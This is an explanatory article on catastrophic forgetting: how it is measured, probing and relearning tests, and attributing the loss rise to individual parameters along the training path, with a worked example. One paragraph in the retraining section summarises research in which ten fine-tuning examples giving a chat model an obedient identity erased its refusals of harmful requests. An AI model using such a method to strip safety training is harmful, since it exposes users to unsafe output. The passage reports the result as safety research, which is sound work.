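# Attributing catastrophic forgetting to individual parameters

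## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, also known as catastrophic interference, is a large loss of performance on a task that a neural network has already learned, caused by training the network on another task. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Wiewel and Yang, 2019) gives the example of a network that can translate between English and German but loses essentially all of that skill after further training on German and French. Below, the "old task" is the one the network learned first, and the "new task" is the one it trains on afterwards.

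Some forgetting was to be expected, because training on a new task moves a network's parameters towards values that suit that task and probably away from those that suited the old one. But van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that in 1986 Hinton and colleagues still thought the damage might be mild, because the effects of the many small changes on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out.

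Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 addition sums that contain a one (1+1 to 1+9 and 2+1 to 9+1) until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on the sums that contain a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to none by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first only gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another, and none of several modified networks eliminated it.

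The same network learns both sets of sums if they are mixed together during training, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. French attributes it to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise to new examples.

### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Most are weights, which multiply the signals passed from one unit to the next. Others are biases, which a unit adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. Let $\theta$ be the list of all parameters and $\theta_i$ its $i$-th entry.

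Training changes $\theta$ so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Classifiers and language models assign a probability to every possible answer, and their usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over examples:

$$L(\theta) = \text{average of } -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to input $x$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that example; at one in a hundred the loss is 4.6 nats.

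The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The entry $g_i = \partial L/\partial\theta_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises when $\theta_i$ alone increases slightly. A plain gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its own slope:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, g_i,$$

with $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the distance. In practice each step uses the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the procedure stochastic gradient descent.

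During new-task training nothing in this rule refers to the old task. Suppose one step moves parameter $i$ by $\delta_i$. The old-task loss $L_A$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_A \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_i}\,\delta_i ,$$

an approximation that is good for steps short enough that the loss surface is nearly flat over their length. As Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, point out, the way an optimiser builds its update does not fix the sign of this sum. A step on the new task may harm the old one or help it.

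Many experiments on forgetting replace the plain step with Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of past gradients and one of past squared gradients:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta_1 m_i + (1-\beta_1)\, g_i, \qquad v_i \leftarrow \beta_2 v_i + (1-\beta_2)\, g_i^2,$$

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

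The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Kingma and Ba suggest default values of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a step size of $\alpha = 0.001$, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

Both additions make it harder to tell what moved a parameter. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the current gradient has a weight of one tenth in the first average and earlier gradients make up the rest, so a parameter can keep moving for a while in a direction that raises the loss on the current batch.

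Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ largely removes the effect of gradient size on step size. If one parameter's gradient stays at 0.001 and another's stays at 1, plain gradient descent moves the second a thousand times as far, while Adam moves both by about $\alpha$ per step. A gradient that keeps changing sign does shorten the steps, because it cancels in $m_i$ but not in $v_i$. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), a study of forgetting in language models, concludes that the size of an update reflects how consistent the gradient's direction is, not how large the gradient is. A parameter with only a slight influence on the new task can therefore move a long way. The constant $\epsilon$ limits this by shrinking the steps of parameters whose $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ is about as small as $\epsilon$ or smaller. A common variant, AdamW, also pulls every parameter towards zero by a small fraction of its value at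 each step, regardless of the gradient.

### The parts of a network

Networks consist of layers of units. In a dense layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, adds its bias, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides small filters across the image, using the same few weights at every position.

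Wiewel and Yang studied a typical small image classifier with two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, 3×3 pixels in size, followed by dense layers of 64, 32 and 10 units, the last giving one probability per class. These sizes imply about 112,000 parameters, of which the first dense layer holds about 100,000. Layers can therefore rank very differently by their total share of a change than by the average share per parameter. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) call layers near the input "lower" and layers near the output "higher".

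Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has these parts:

- The input embeddings form a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row of each token in the text, which gives it one vector per position.
- Attention layers move information between positions. Their weight matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, and the match between one position's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value flows in.
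- MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") are small stacks of dense layers that process each position separately.
- Normalisation layers rescale the vectors to a standard size. They hold very few parameters, typically one multiplier per coordinate and sometimes a bias.
- The output embeddings are the rows of the last matrix, again one per token. The score of token $t$ is the product $z_t = w_t \cdot h$ of its row $w_t$ with the final vector $h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_s e^{z_s}$.

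Some models use a single table for both kinds of embedding. Where there are two, they train differently. *A Deafening Silence* gives the gradient of the loss for an output row as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h ,$$

where the bracket equals one for the correct token and zero for all others. A step thus pulls the correct token's row towards $h$ and pushes every other row away from $h$, in proportion to the probability its token received. This happens at every position in the training text, even to tokens that never occur in it. An input row receives a gradient only when its token occurs.

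### The usual measures

The simplest measures compare the network before and after new-task training on a fixed set of old-task examples:

$$\Delta L_A = L_A(\theta_{\text{after}}) - L_A(\theta_{\text{before}}), \qquad \text{fall in accuracy} = a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}},$$

where $a$ is the fraction of examples the network gets right. Each is a scalar measure, one number for the whole network.

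*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports both the loss and the number of correct answers for a repeat of the addition experiment with 16 sums in each set. The loss was the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. After a single pass through the twos, the mean loss on the ones rose from 0.038 to 0.734, and the number of correct answers dropped from 16 to 8.6. After five passes, the mean loss was 1.41 and the number of correct answers was 2.8.

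Loss and accuracy don't always change together. If the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the loss rises by half a nat but accuracy stays the same. Work on individual parameters mostly uses loss because accuracy has no useful gradient; it stays constant under almost any tiny change to a parameter and then jumps. Neither measure shows whether the network has lost the old knowledge, because a network can score badly on a task and still relearn it unusually fast.

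For longer sequences of tasks, researchers often report average accuracy over all tasks trained on so far. This average doesn't distinguish forgetting a task from failing to learn it. Van de Ven and colleagues note that a network with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore defined forgetting separately. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$. The forgetting of task $j$, and the average over all earlier tasks, are

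$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k}\, a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}, \qquad F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} f_j^k .$$

Suppose accuracy on the first task is 0.7 just after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the second, third and fourth tasks. Forgetting on the first task is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Backward transfer, an older measure from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, starts from the accuracy just after learning, 0.7, so it gives a loss of only 0.2. It excludes the 0.1 gained after the second task and later lost. Forgetting is negative when later training raises accuracy on an old task above its previous best.

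### Three settings

The relationship between the old and new tasks affects how much a network forgets and where forgetting can arise. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings: the network is told which task each test example belongs to, it isn't told and doesn't need to infer the task, or it isn't told and must infer it. The paper's running example is Split MNIST, which divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).

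In task-incremental learning, the network is given the task's identity along with the image, so it only has to choose between that task's classes, such as 2 and 3. It can have a separate output layer, or head, for each task on top of a shared body. Wiewel and Yang trained such a network first on the ten digits and then, with a new head, on ten kinds of clothing. The new task's loss does not depend on the old head, so plain gradient steps leave that head unchanged, and all the forgetting must come from the shared layers.

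Domain-incremental learning keeps the labels the same across tasks but changes the inputs. In Split MNIST, the network classifies each digit as odd or even, whichever pair it comes from, and uses the same output layer for every task. Another common version applies one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image in the new task. Shuffled images don't resemble natural ones, and Ramasesh and colleagues made a more realistic version from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs sorted into broad categories with several subclasses each. Their network predicts the broad category in both tasks, but the second task uses images from different subclasses.

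In class-incremental learning, each new task adds classes to a shared output layer. After all five parts of Split MNIST, the network must choose among ten digits, and tell a 1 from a 2 even though it never trained on the two together. The softmax gradient above also applies here. While the network trains on 2 and 3, the answers 0 and 1 are never correct, so every step lowers their scores on the new images, and on old images too to the extent that they produce similar activations. Changes to the output layer alone can therefore cause much of the forgetting.

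Forgetting in this setting is also very uneven across classes, even when training includes stored examples of the old classes. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports an average gap of more than 0.55 in forgetting between the most and least forgotten classes, and 0.71 in the worst case.

Language models fit these settings only loosely, because they use the same output layer, covering the whole vocabulary, for every task. Ruscio and colleagues, for instance, trained models to classify the sentiment of a text and then the topic of news articles. In one condition, the topic task reused the sentiment task's answer tokens, which is closer to domain-incremental learning. In the other, it had its own answer tokens, which is closer to class-incremental learning.

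### From one number to many parameters

The network in the addition experiment had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with 2,600 weights and 74 biases between them. Training on the twos could change all of these parameters, but the published results report the rise in error and the drop in correct answers for the whole network. Wiewel and Yang aimed to replace such measures with a separate one for each parameter.

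Such figures need an interpretation because the effect of changing one parameter on the loss depends on the values of the others. Attributing forgetting to a parameter might mean that its changes, summed over training, account for part of the rise in old-task loss. It might instead mean that the loss would have risen less had the parameter stayed fixed, or that restoring its earlier value afterwards recovers some of the old performance. These are different quantities and may identify different parameters. Attribution therefore requires defining what it means for a parameter to cause the rise, as well as finding which parameters did.

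## What a loss or accuracy figure leaves out

A rise in old-task loss does not show where in the network the damage occurred, whether helpful changes offset part of it, or whether the old knowledge is gone.

Two image classifiers might both fall from 90% to 50% accuracy on the old task because of changes to different parameters. In one, new-task training changed only the output layer, so copying the old output layer back restores accuracy to 90%. In the other, training changed only the first layer's filters, so copying the old output layer back has no effect because that layer never changed.

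Helpful and harmful parameter changes can also offset each other. Suppose the changes to half the parameters raise old-task loss by 0.9 nats, the changes to the other half lower it by 0.7, and the effects add. The measured rise is 0.2 nats, the same as in a network where changes to one layer raised the loss by 0.2 and changes to the other layers had no effect. But in the first network, blocking the harmful changes would have left old-task loss 0.7 nats lower than it was before training on the new task.

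Offsetting gains and losses are easier to measure across test questions than across parameters. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) separately counts the questions that a language model answers correctly before a stage of further training but wrongly afterwards, and those it answers wrongly before but correctly afterwards. A model that loses 15 questions out of 100 and gains 15 others has the same accuracy as before. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on culture and general knowledge, but also substantial gains in mathematics. The counts need a correction for guessing, because a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both times will go from right to wrong on about a quarter of them by chance.

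An accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it retains but no longer expresses. A language model that knows capital cities might train on questions whose answers are all years, and afterwards answer every question with a year. Its accuracy on capitals would be zero. Its hidden layers might still link Portugal to Lisbon while the output layer favours years, or the link itself might be gone. Harmon and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in models specialised for programming, which could answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, making the answer hard to extract.

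### Reading old classes from hidden layers

Researchers can look for surviving knowledge by bypassing the network's output layer with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the role of individual layers. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it and records the activation vector $h$ at one layer. The researcher then trains only a new weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$, so that $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$ predicts the label. The probe's accuracy on new examples shows how well a linear rule can separate the classes at that layer.

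Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used probes to measure forgetting. They point out that if training only shuffled the order of the units feeding the output layer, accuracy would collapse because each weight would multiply the wrong unit. No information would be lost, and a new linear layer could use all of it.

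In one experiment, an image classifier learned CIFAR-100 as ten tasks of ten classes each. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% just after learning it to 20.8% after the tenth task, but a probe on the final network still reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide ended with a similar accuracy from its own output (21.2%), while the probe reached 70.5%.

Probes at several depths can also roughly locate the forgetting. When a network learned CIFAR-10 as two tasks, its accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%. Probe accuracy fell by only 5.7 points at the last block of layers and rose slightly at the first block. Most of the fall therefore came from a mismatch between the last block's activations and the output layer that takes them as input.

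*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) separates two measures of forgetting. Shallow forgetting, the usual measure, is the drop in the network's own accuracy on a task since it learned that task. Deep forgetting is the same drop in the accuracy of a probe on the network's last hidden layer.

They used these to study replay, which mixes stored old examples into new-task training. A small store was enough to limit deep forgetting, but limiting shallow forgetting took a far larger one, and the gap between the two closed only when the store held nearly all the old data. Their explanation is that a few stored examples of a class end up tightly clustered in the last hidden layer. Many boundaries then separate the stored examples perfectly, but most of these boundaries misclassify old examples outside the store.

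Deep forgetting was not always small. In a variant with four tasks of 25 classes, only ten units before the output layer and 5% of the old data in the store, Lanzillotta and colleagues measured these losses in percentage points:

| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

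Even so, a high probe score can give too favourable a picture. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, note that a probe may do well on a task before the network has trained on it, because earlier tasks have already taught it useful features. They therefore divide what the network lost by what it had gained. If accuracy on a task is $a_0$ before the network trains on it, $a_1$ just afterwards and $a_2$ after some later tasks, relative forgetting is

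$$\frac{a_1 - a_2}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

Suppose probe accuracy is 60% before the task, 70% just after it and 61% later, while output accuracy goes from 20% to 70% to 25%. Probe accuracy falls by 9 points and output accuracy by 45, but each fall is 90% of the earlier gain.

On a sequence of 19 tasks with five classes of photographs each, networks lost nearly all of their gain by both measures, except on the first few tasks. For each of these, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence without that task. By the end, probes did almost as well on the omitted task in this network as in the one that had trained on it, so most of what looked like surviving knowledge could have come from the other tasks. The 64.8% on CIFAR-100 needs the same comparison, since nine later tasks with similar photographs may have taught the network much of what the probe used. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov,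 2021) cites studies in which probes extracted significant information from networks with random weights, so chance accuracy is also too low a baseline.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. One hidden unit holds $i+j$, another holds $k$ and a third holds $i+j+k$, but the output depends only on the third. Probes recover $i+j$ and $k$ perfectly from the other two units, which have no effect on the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing.

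The network's accuracy has collapsed after forgetting, so it is not using the information well. But the probe may not have found what the network relied on before. Thousands of labelled examples from the old task may be enough for a probe to find some other cue that separates the classes.

A network may also retain information that a linear probe fails to find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes sentence structure that a non-linear probe recovered more accurately than a linear one. Deep forgetting, as measured above, therefore shows only that the classes have become harder to separate with a linear rule. More flexible probes can find information that survives in another form, but they are also more likely to learn the task themselves.

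### Retraining on old examples

Another way to test for stored knowledge is to retrain the network briefly and see whether the old performance returns. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and an employer, so that they controlled exactly which facts a model had seen. They first trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of these people. They then trained it on the old task, answering questions about the same people, and next on the new task, answering questions about 20,000 others. Within 150 steps of new-task training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

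They then took the model at many points in training, retrained it for one pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so retraining could restore the model's way of answering but could not supply missing facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of the new task. These figures count only answers that match in full, which is a stricter standard than the 10% figure, which counts answers with a correct first token.

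This is strong evidence that the facts had survived. Zheng and colleagues call such a loss spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to the task. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports old facts that became inaccessible and then partly returned while the model trained only on new facts.

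Half of the old questions is a lot of retraining data, but in a separate test on safety training, Zheng and colleagues needed only ten examples. The chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat at first resisted every harmful request in a standard test set. After ten epochs of training on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, it resisted none. Ten epochs on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals from the original model, brought the rate back to about 99%. This result is harder to interpret than the one on biographies, because refusing is a single general behaviour and ten examples might be enough to teach it afresh. To rule that out, one would have to train a similar model that had never learned to refuse, using the same ten examples.

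To prevent the loss in the biography experiment, they froze the input embeddings and bottom layers during new-task training, because their analysis of the weight changes pointed to these parts. All the methods below kept accuracy on the new task above 99%:

| Method | Old-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.2% |
| Best other method without stored old data | 22.6% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% |
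| Replay with 20% of the old data | 76.9% |
| Replay with 50% of the old data | 80.6% |

Freezing thus prevented just over a third of the loss, almost all of which was recoverable. It also hurts performance when the new task requires more change. In a test where a model learned a series of edited facts, freezing the bottom six layers lowered the success rate from 62% to 51%, while freezing only the bottom layer, and only after the first set of edits, raised it to 71%.

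### Fast suppression and slow decay

Whether old knowledge survives may depend on how long new-task training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked a model's behaviour and hidden representations for up to ten million steps. They generated text from an artificial grammar whose rules expand each symbol into two others, over four levels, to produce 16-token sequences. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They pretrained a small transformer on this grammar, then deleted three expansions per symbol and continued training on text from the remaining rules, so the model had no new rules to learn.

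At first, deleted rules made up about half of the rules in the model's generated text. Their share soon fell to nearly zero, first for the rules that produce tokens and last for those at the top of the hierarchy.

To see what remained inside the model, they replaced a kept rule in the input with a deleted equivalent and compared the resulting hidden vectors. The vectors stayed almost identical until training had run for orders of magnitude longer than the suppression took. A linear probe gave the same result. They trained the probe only on text with kept rules and tested it on text with deleted ones, so it could not have learned a new cue for the deleted rules.

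This model, at least, also continued to use the information that the probe found. When the earlier part of a text contained deleted rules, the model still predicted a permitted next token almost as well as possible, until the hidden vectors began to change.

The two changes also appear to have different causes. Because Adam's steps are about as long as the learning rate $\eta$, a steady push moves a parameter about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but random pushes move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for a steady push and $1/\eta^2$ for random ones. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, the suppression time followed $1/\eta$ and the decay time followed $1/\eta^2$, which fits a slow decay caused by accumulated noise from random batches. They also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens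 that were already very unlikely, and the representations decayed at the same rate. The parameters responsible for early forgetting may thus differ from those responsible for the later decay.

A similar pattern appeared in a transformer trained first on mixed English and French text and then on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. In larger code-writing models, this delay appeared only in some cases.

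When the researchers in the French experiment resumed bilingual training from the model at step 100, it recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, recovery took almost as long as a model trained only on English took to learn French. A relearning test needs this kind of control because otherwise some new learning could be mistaken for recovery.

Slow relearning can also mislead. In the grammar experiment, relearning the deleted rules began to take longer while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. Luo and colleagues explain that continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable, so retraining had more suppression to undo. The model even relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than an untrained network learned them. These relearning times come from a single training run.

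### Uses of a single figure

Loss and accuracy are still the right measures for many purposes. They need only test examples and a run of the network before and after training, whereas a probe needs access to the activations and a retraining test needs further training. They can also be compared across networks of different sizes and designs, whose individual parameters do not correspond.

Most importantly, loss and accuracy figures measure what users experience. A chat model that complies with harmful requests is unsafe even if training on ten examples would restore its refusals. The rise in old-task loss is also the total that individual parameters' contributions should add up to.

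## Dividing the rise in loss among parameters along the training path

Wiewel and Yang divide the rise in old-task loss among parameters by tracking it through each update of new-task training. Each update changes every parameter slightly, and they use the old-task gradient to estimate how much each change raises or lowers that loss. A parameter's contribution is the sum of these estimates over all updates. It is positive if the parameter's changes raised the loss overall and negative if they lowered it.

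### From a path integral to one sum per parameter

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters at the end of old-task training, $\theta_T$ the parameters after $T$ updates on the new task, and $\delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ the movement in one update. Straight lines between successive positions turn the updates into a continuous path. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $\theta_t + s\delta_t$ travels along one of these lines, and by the chain rule the old-task loss changes at the rate

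$$\frac{d}{ds} L_A(\theta_t + s\delta_t) = \sum_i \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t + s\delta_t)\;\delta_{t,i}.$$

Integrating this rate over $s$ gives the exact change in loss during the update. Adding up the changes for all updates gives the whole rise, because each update starts from the loss at which the previous one ended. The sum over updates and the sum over parameters can then change places:

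$$\Delta L_A = \sum_i C_i, \qquad C_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \delta_{t,i} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t + s\delta_t)\, ds .$$

$C_i$ is the contribution of parameter $i$. The contributions add up exactly to the rise in old-task loss, since no step so far is approximate. The contribution of a layer is the sum over its parameters. The total depends only on where training starts and ends, but its division among parameters can also depend on the path and the choice of coordinates.

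In practice, Wiewel and Yang replace the integral with a single gradient per update:

$$C_i \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t)\;\delta_{t,i}.$$

The gradient has to be recomputed at every update because it is usually close to zero at the end of old-task training, and a forecast based on that gradient alone would predict almost no forgetting. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested more careful linear forecasts on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves a model's original weights fixed. Their linear model predicted the effects of small parameter changes well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five forecasts of forgetting built on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting one fact took a parameter change about 18 times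 larger than any they had used to validate the linear model.

### The calculation step by step

1. Choose a fixed set of old-task examples, record the loss on them, and set a running total of zero for every parameter.
2. Compute the gradient of the old-task loss at the current parameters, but do not use it for training.
3. Make an ordinary update on the new task and record how far each parameter moved.
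4. Multiply each parameter's movement by its old-task gradient and add the product to its running total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until new-task training ends.
6. Add up all the running totals and compare the result with the measured rise in old-task loss.

Because the third step records the actual movement, the method works with any optimiser. Under Adam, for example, the movement already includes the effects of momentum and of dividing by recent gradient size. The gradient and the loss must be computed on the same examples with the same network settings, or the comparison at the end will fail for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

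Wiewel and Yang consider the calculation most useful just after the switch to the new task, when old-task loss rises fastest. They suggest computing extra gradients at points between updates if the total is too far from the true change.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its old-task loss is

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2 + 4b^2\right).$$

The gradient is $(a, 4b)$. Old-task training has ended at the minimum, $(0, 0)$, and new-task training moves the parameters to $(1, 0.5)$ in two equal steps of $(0.5, 0.25)$. The old-task loss rises from 0 to 1.

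| Step | Gradient at start of step | Contributions of $a$ and $b$ | Gradient at midpoint | Contributions of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 and 0.25 | (0.75, 1.5) | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| Total | | 0.25 and 0.25 | | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Gradients from the start of each step account for only half of the rise. They assign none of it to the first step, because the slope is zero at the minimum. Midpoint gradients give the exact rise here because the slope changes at a constant rate along each step. Shorter steps also reduce the error. With start-of-step gradients, ten equal steps would account for 0.9 of the rise and a hundred for 0.99.

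Parameter $a$ moved twice as far as $b$ but contributed no more to the rise in loss, because the loss has four times the curvature in the direction of $b$. Ranking the parameters by distance moved would have put $a$ first.

In this example the start-of-step gradients at least divide the rise in the right proportions. In a real network they might not, and the final comparison can't detect this. If the calculation gives one parameter 0.1 too much and another 0.1 too little, the total is still correct.

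### Accuracy and cost

The errors can be much larger than in the example. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, used the same sum to study learning on a single task, a method they call Loss Change Allocation. They trained four kinds of image classifier and compared the sum with the true fall in training loss. With one gradient per update, the sum always overstated the fall, by 75% to about 4,250% of the true change. The loss surfaces mostly curved upwards, so the slope at the start of a downhill step was steeper than the average slope along it. If old-task loss curves the same way, the simple sum will understate forgetting, as it does in the example.

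Lan and colleagues reduced the error to less than 0.3% with Simpson's rule, which replaces the starting gradient with a weighted average of three:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\left[\,g(\theta_t) + 4\,g\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_t+\theta_{t+1}}{2}\right) + g(\theta_{t+1})\right].$$

The gradient at the end of one update is also the gradient at the start of the next, so this takes two gradients per update instead of one. Where the error was still too large, they divided the step further, until the sum was within 0.001 of the true change in loss in each update and within 1% over the whole run. Wiewel and Yang describe comparing their sums with the true change but do not report how close they were.

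Most of the computing time is due to the size of the dataset, since Lan and colleagues computed each gradient over the entire training set. For ResNet-20, a classifier with about 273,000 parameters, this took 18 to 20 seconds per update on one graphics processor, or more than 25 hours for 5,000 updates. Saving every parameter's contribution took 1.2 megabytes per update, or about 6 gigabytes in all. Researchers who need only the final contributions can instead keep a single running total per parameter.

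Loss Change Allocation can be estimated from a sample of the data. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to a translation transformer and computed each gradient on a fresh small batch, which only doubled the training time. This shortcut ranked the parts of the model in nearly the same order as the full calculation on 10,000 sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.905, where 1 means identical order. However, the comparison covered whole layers and embedding tables, and a sample that ranks layers correctly may still be too noisy to rank individual weights.

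Wiewel and Yang's method also requires old-task examples throughout new-task training, whereas the usual measures need them only before and after. A researcher who has saved the parameters at every update can do the calculation later, but still needs the old data. The method is therefore better suited to studying forgetting than to preventing it in a system that has discarded its old examples.

### Contributions by layer in three settings

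Wiewel and Yang used the same small image classifier in all three settings. They trained it with Adam for ten epochs per task, with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 128 images. Because forgetting varies with the random initial weights, they ran each experiment ten times and reported averages and standard deviations.

| Setting | Tasks | Total contribution of each dense layer | Average contribution per neuron |
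|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | MNIST digits, then FashionMNIST clothing | Falls towards the output | Roughly constant, and lowest overall |
| Domain-incremental | MNIST digits with a different fixed shuffle of the pixels for each task | Falls towards the output | Roughly constant, but higher |
| Class-incremental | Split MNIST, two digits at a time | Rises towards the output | Rises towards the output, and highest overall |

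The dense layers contributed more than the convolutional layers in every setting, and weights contributed more than biases. Total forgetting was lowest in the task-incremental setting and highest in the class-incremental one.

The decline towards the output in the first two settings may reflect little more than layer size. Wiewel and Yang expected it because the number of neurons falls from 64 to 10. The number of weights falls much more steeply, from about 100,000 in the first dense layer to 320 in the last, so the comparison between layers depends on whether it is made per neuron or per weight. Each neuron in the first dense layer has 1,568 incoming weights and each one in the output layer has 32. If a neuron in one layer contributes as much as a neuron in the other, the average weight in the output layer contributes 49 times as much as the average weight in the first dense layer.

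Layer size can't explain the class-incremental result, in which the smallest dense layer contributed the most. One possible explanation is that training on new classes lowers the scores of old ones in a shared output layer. Wiewel and Yang cite an earlier suggestion by Sebastian Farquhar and Yarin Gal that split MNIST produces larger gradients in the last layer because its images resemble each other more than shuffled images do. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

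The output layer's contribution also can't be compared directly across settings. In the task-incremental setting, the old output layer doesn't train on the new task, so its contribution is zero, although leftover momentum or weight decay could still move it slightly. The old output layer may fit the changed activations very badly, but the calculation assigns all of the resulting rise in loss to the shared layers, because only they moved.

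The weights of the second convolutional layer lowered old-task loss on average, but the results varied widely between runs in the class-incremental setting. A small negative contribution may not be reliable, because a sum that uses only the gradients at the start of each step can understate the rise in loss, and a more accurate sum might make the contribution positive.

Wiewel and Yang caution that the contributions are difficult to interpret because they depend heavily on the architecture, initial weights, optimiser and other training choices. They compare the three settings only for a fixed network, and say that their experiments are too limited to explain in general why the last layers dominate in class-incremental learning. They also did not test whether freezing the output layer would have prevented the forgetting.

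### Synaptic Intelligence

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduced the idea of dividing a path integral among parameters and used it to prevent forgetting. While the network learns the old task, Synaptic Intelligence credits each parameter with part of the fall in that task's loss. The method later penalises changes to the parameters with the most credit relative to how far they moved.

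Let $\omega_i$ be the fall in loss credited to parameter $i$ during old-task training, $\Delta_i$ the distance it moved, and $\tilde\theta_i$ its value at the end. New-task training then minimises

$$L_B + c\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \tilde\theta_i)^2, \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi},$$

where $c$ sets the overall strength of the penalty and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With several old tasks, $\Omega_i$ is the sum of one such ratio for each task.

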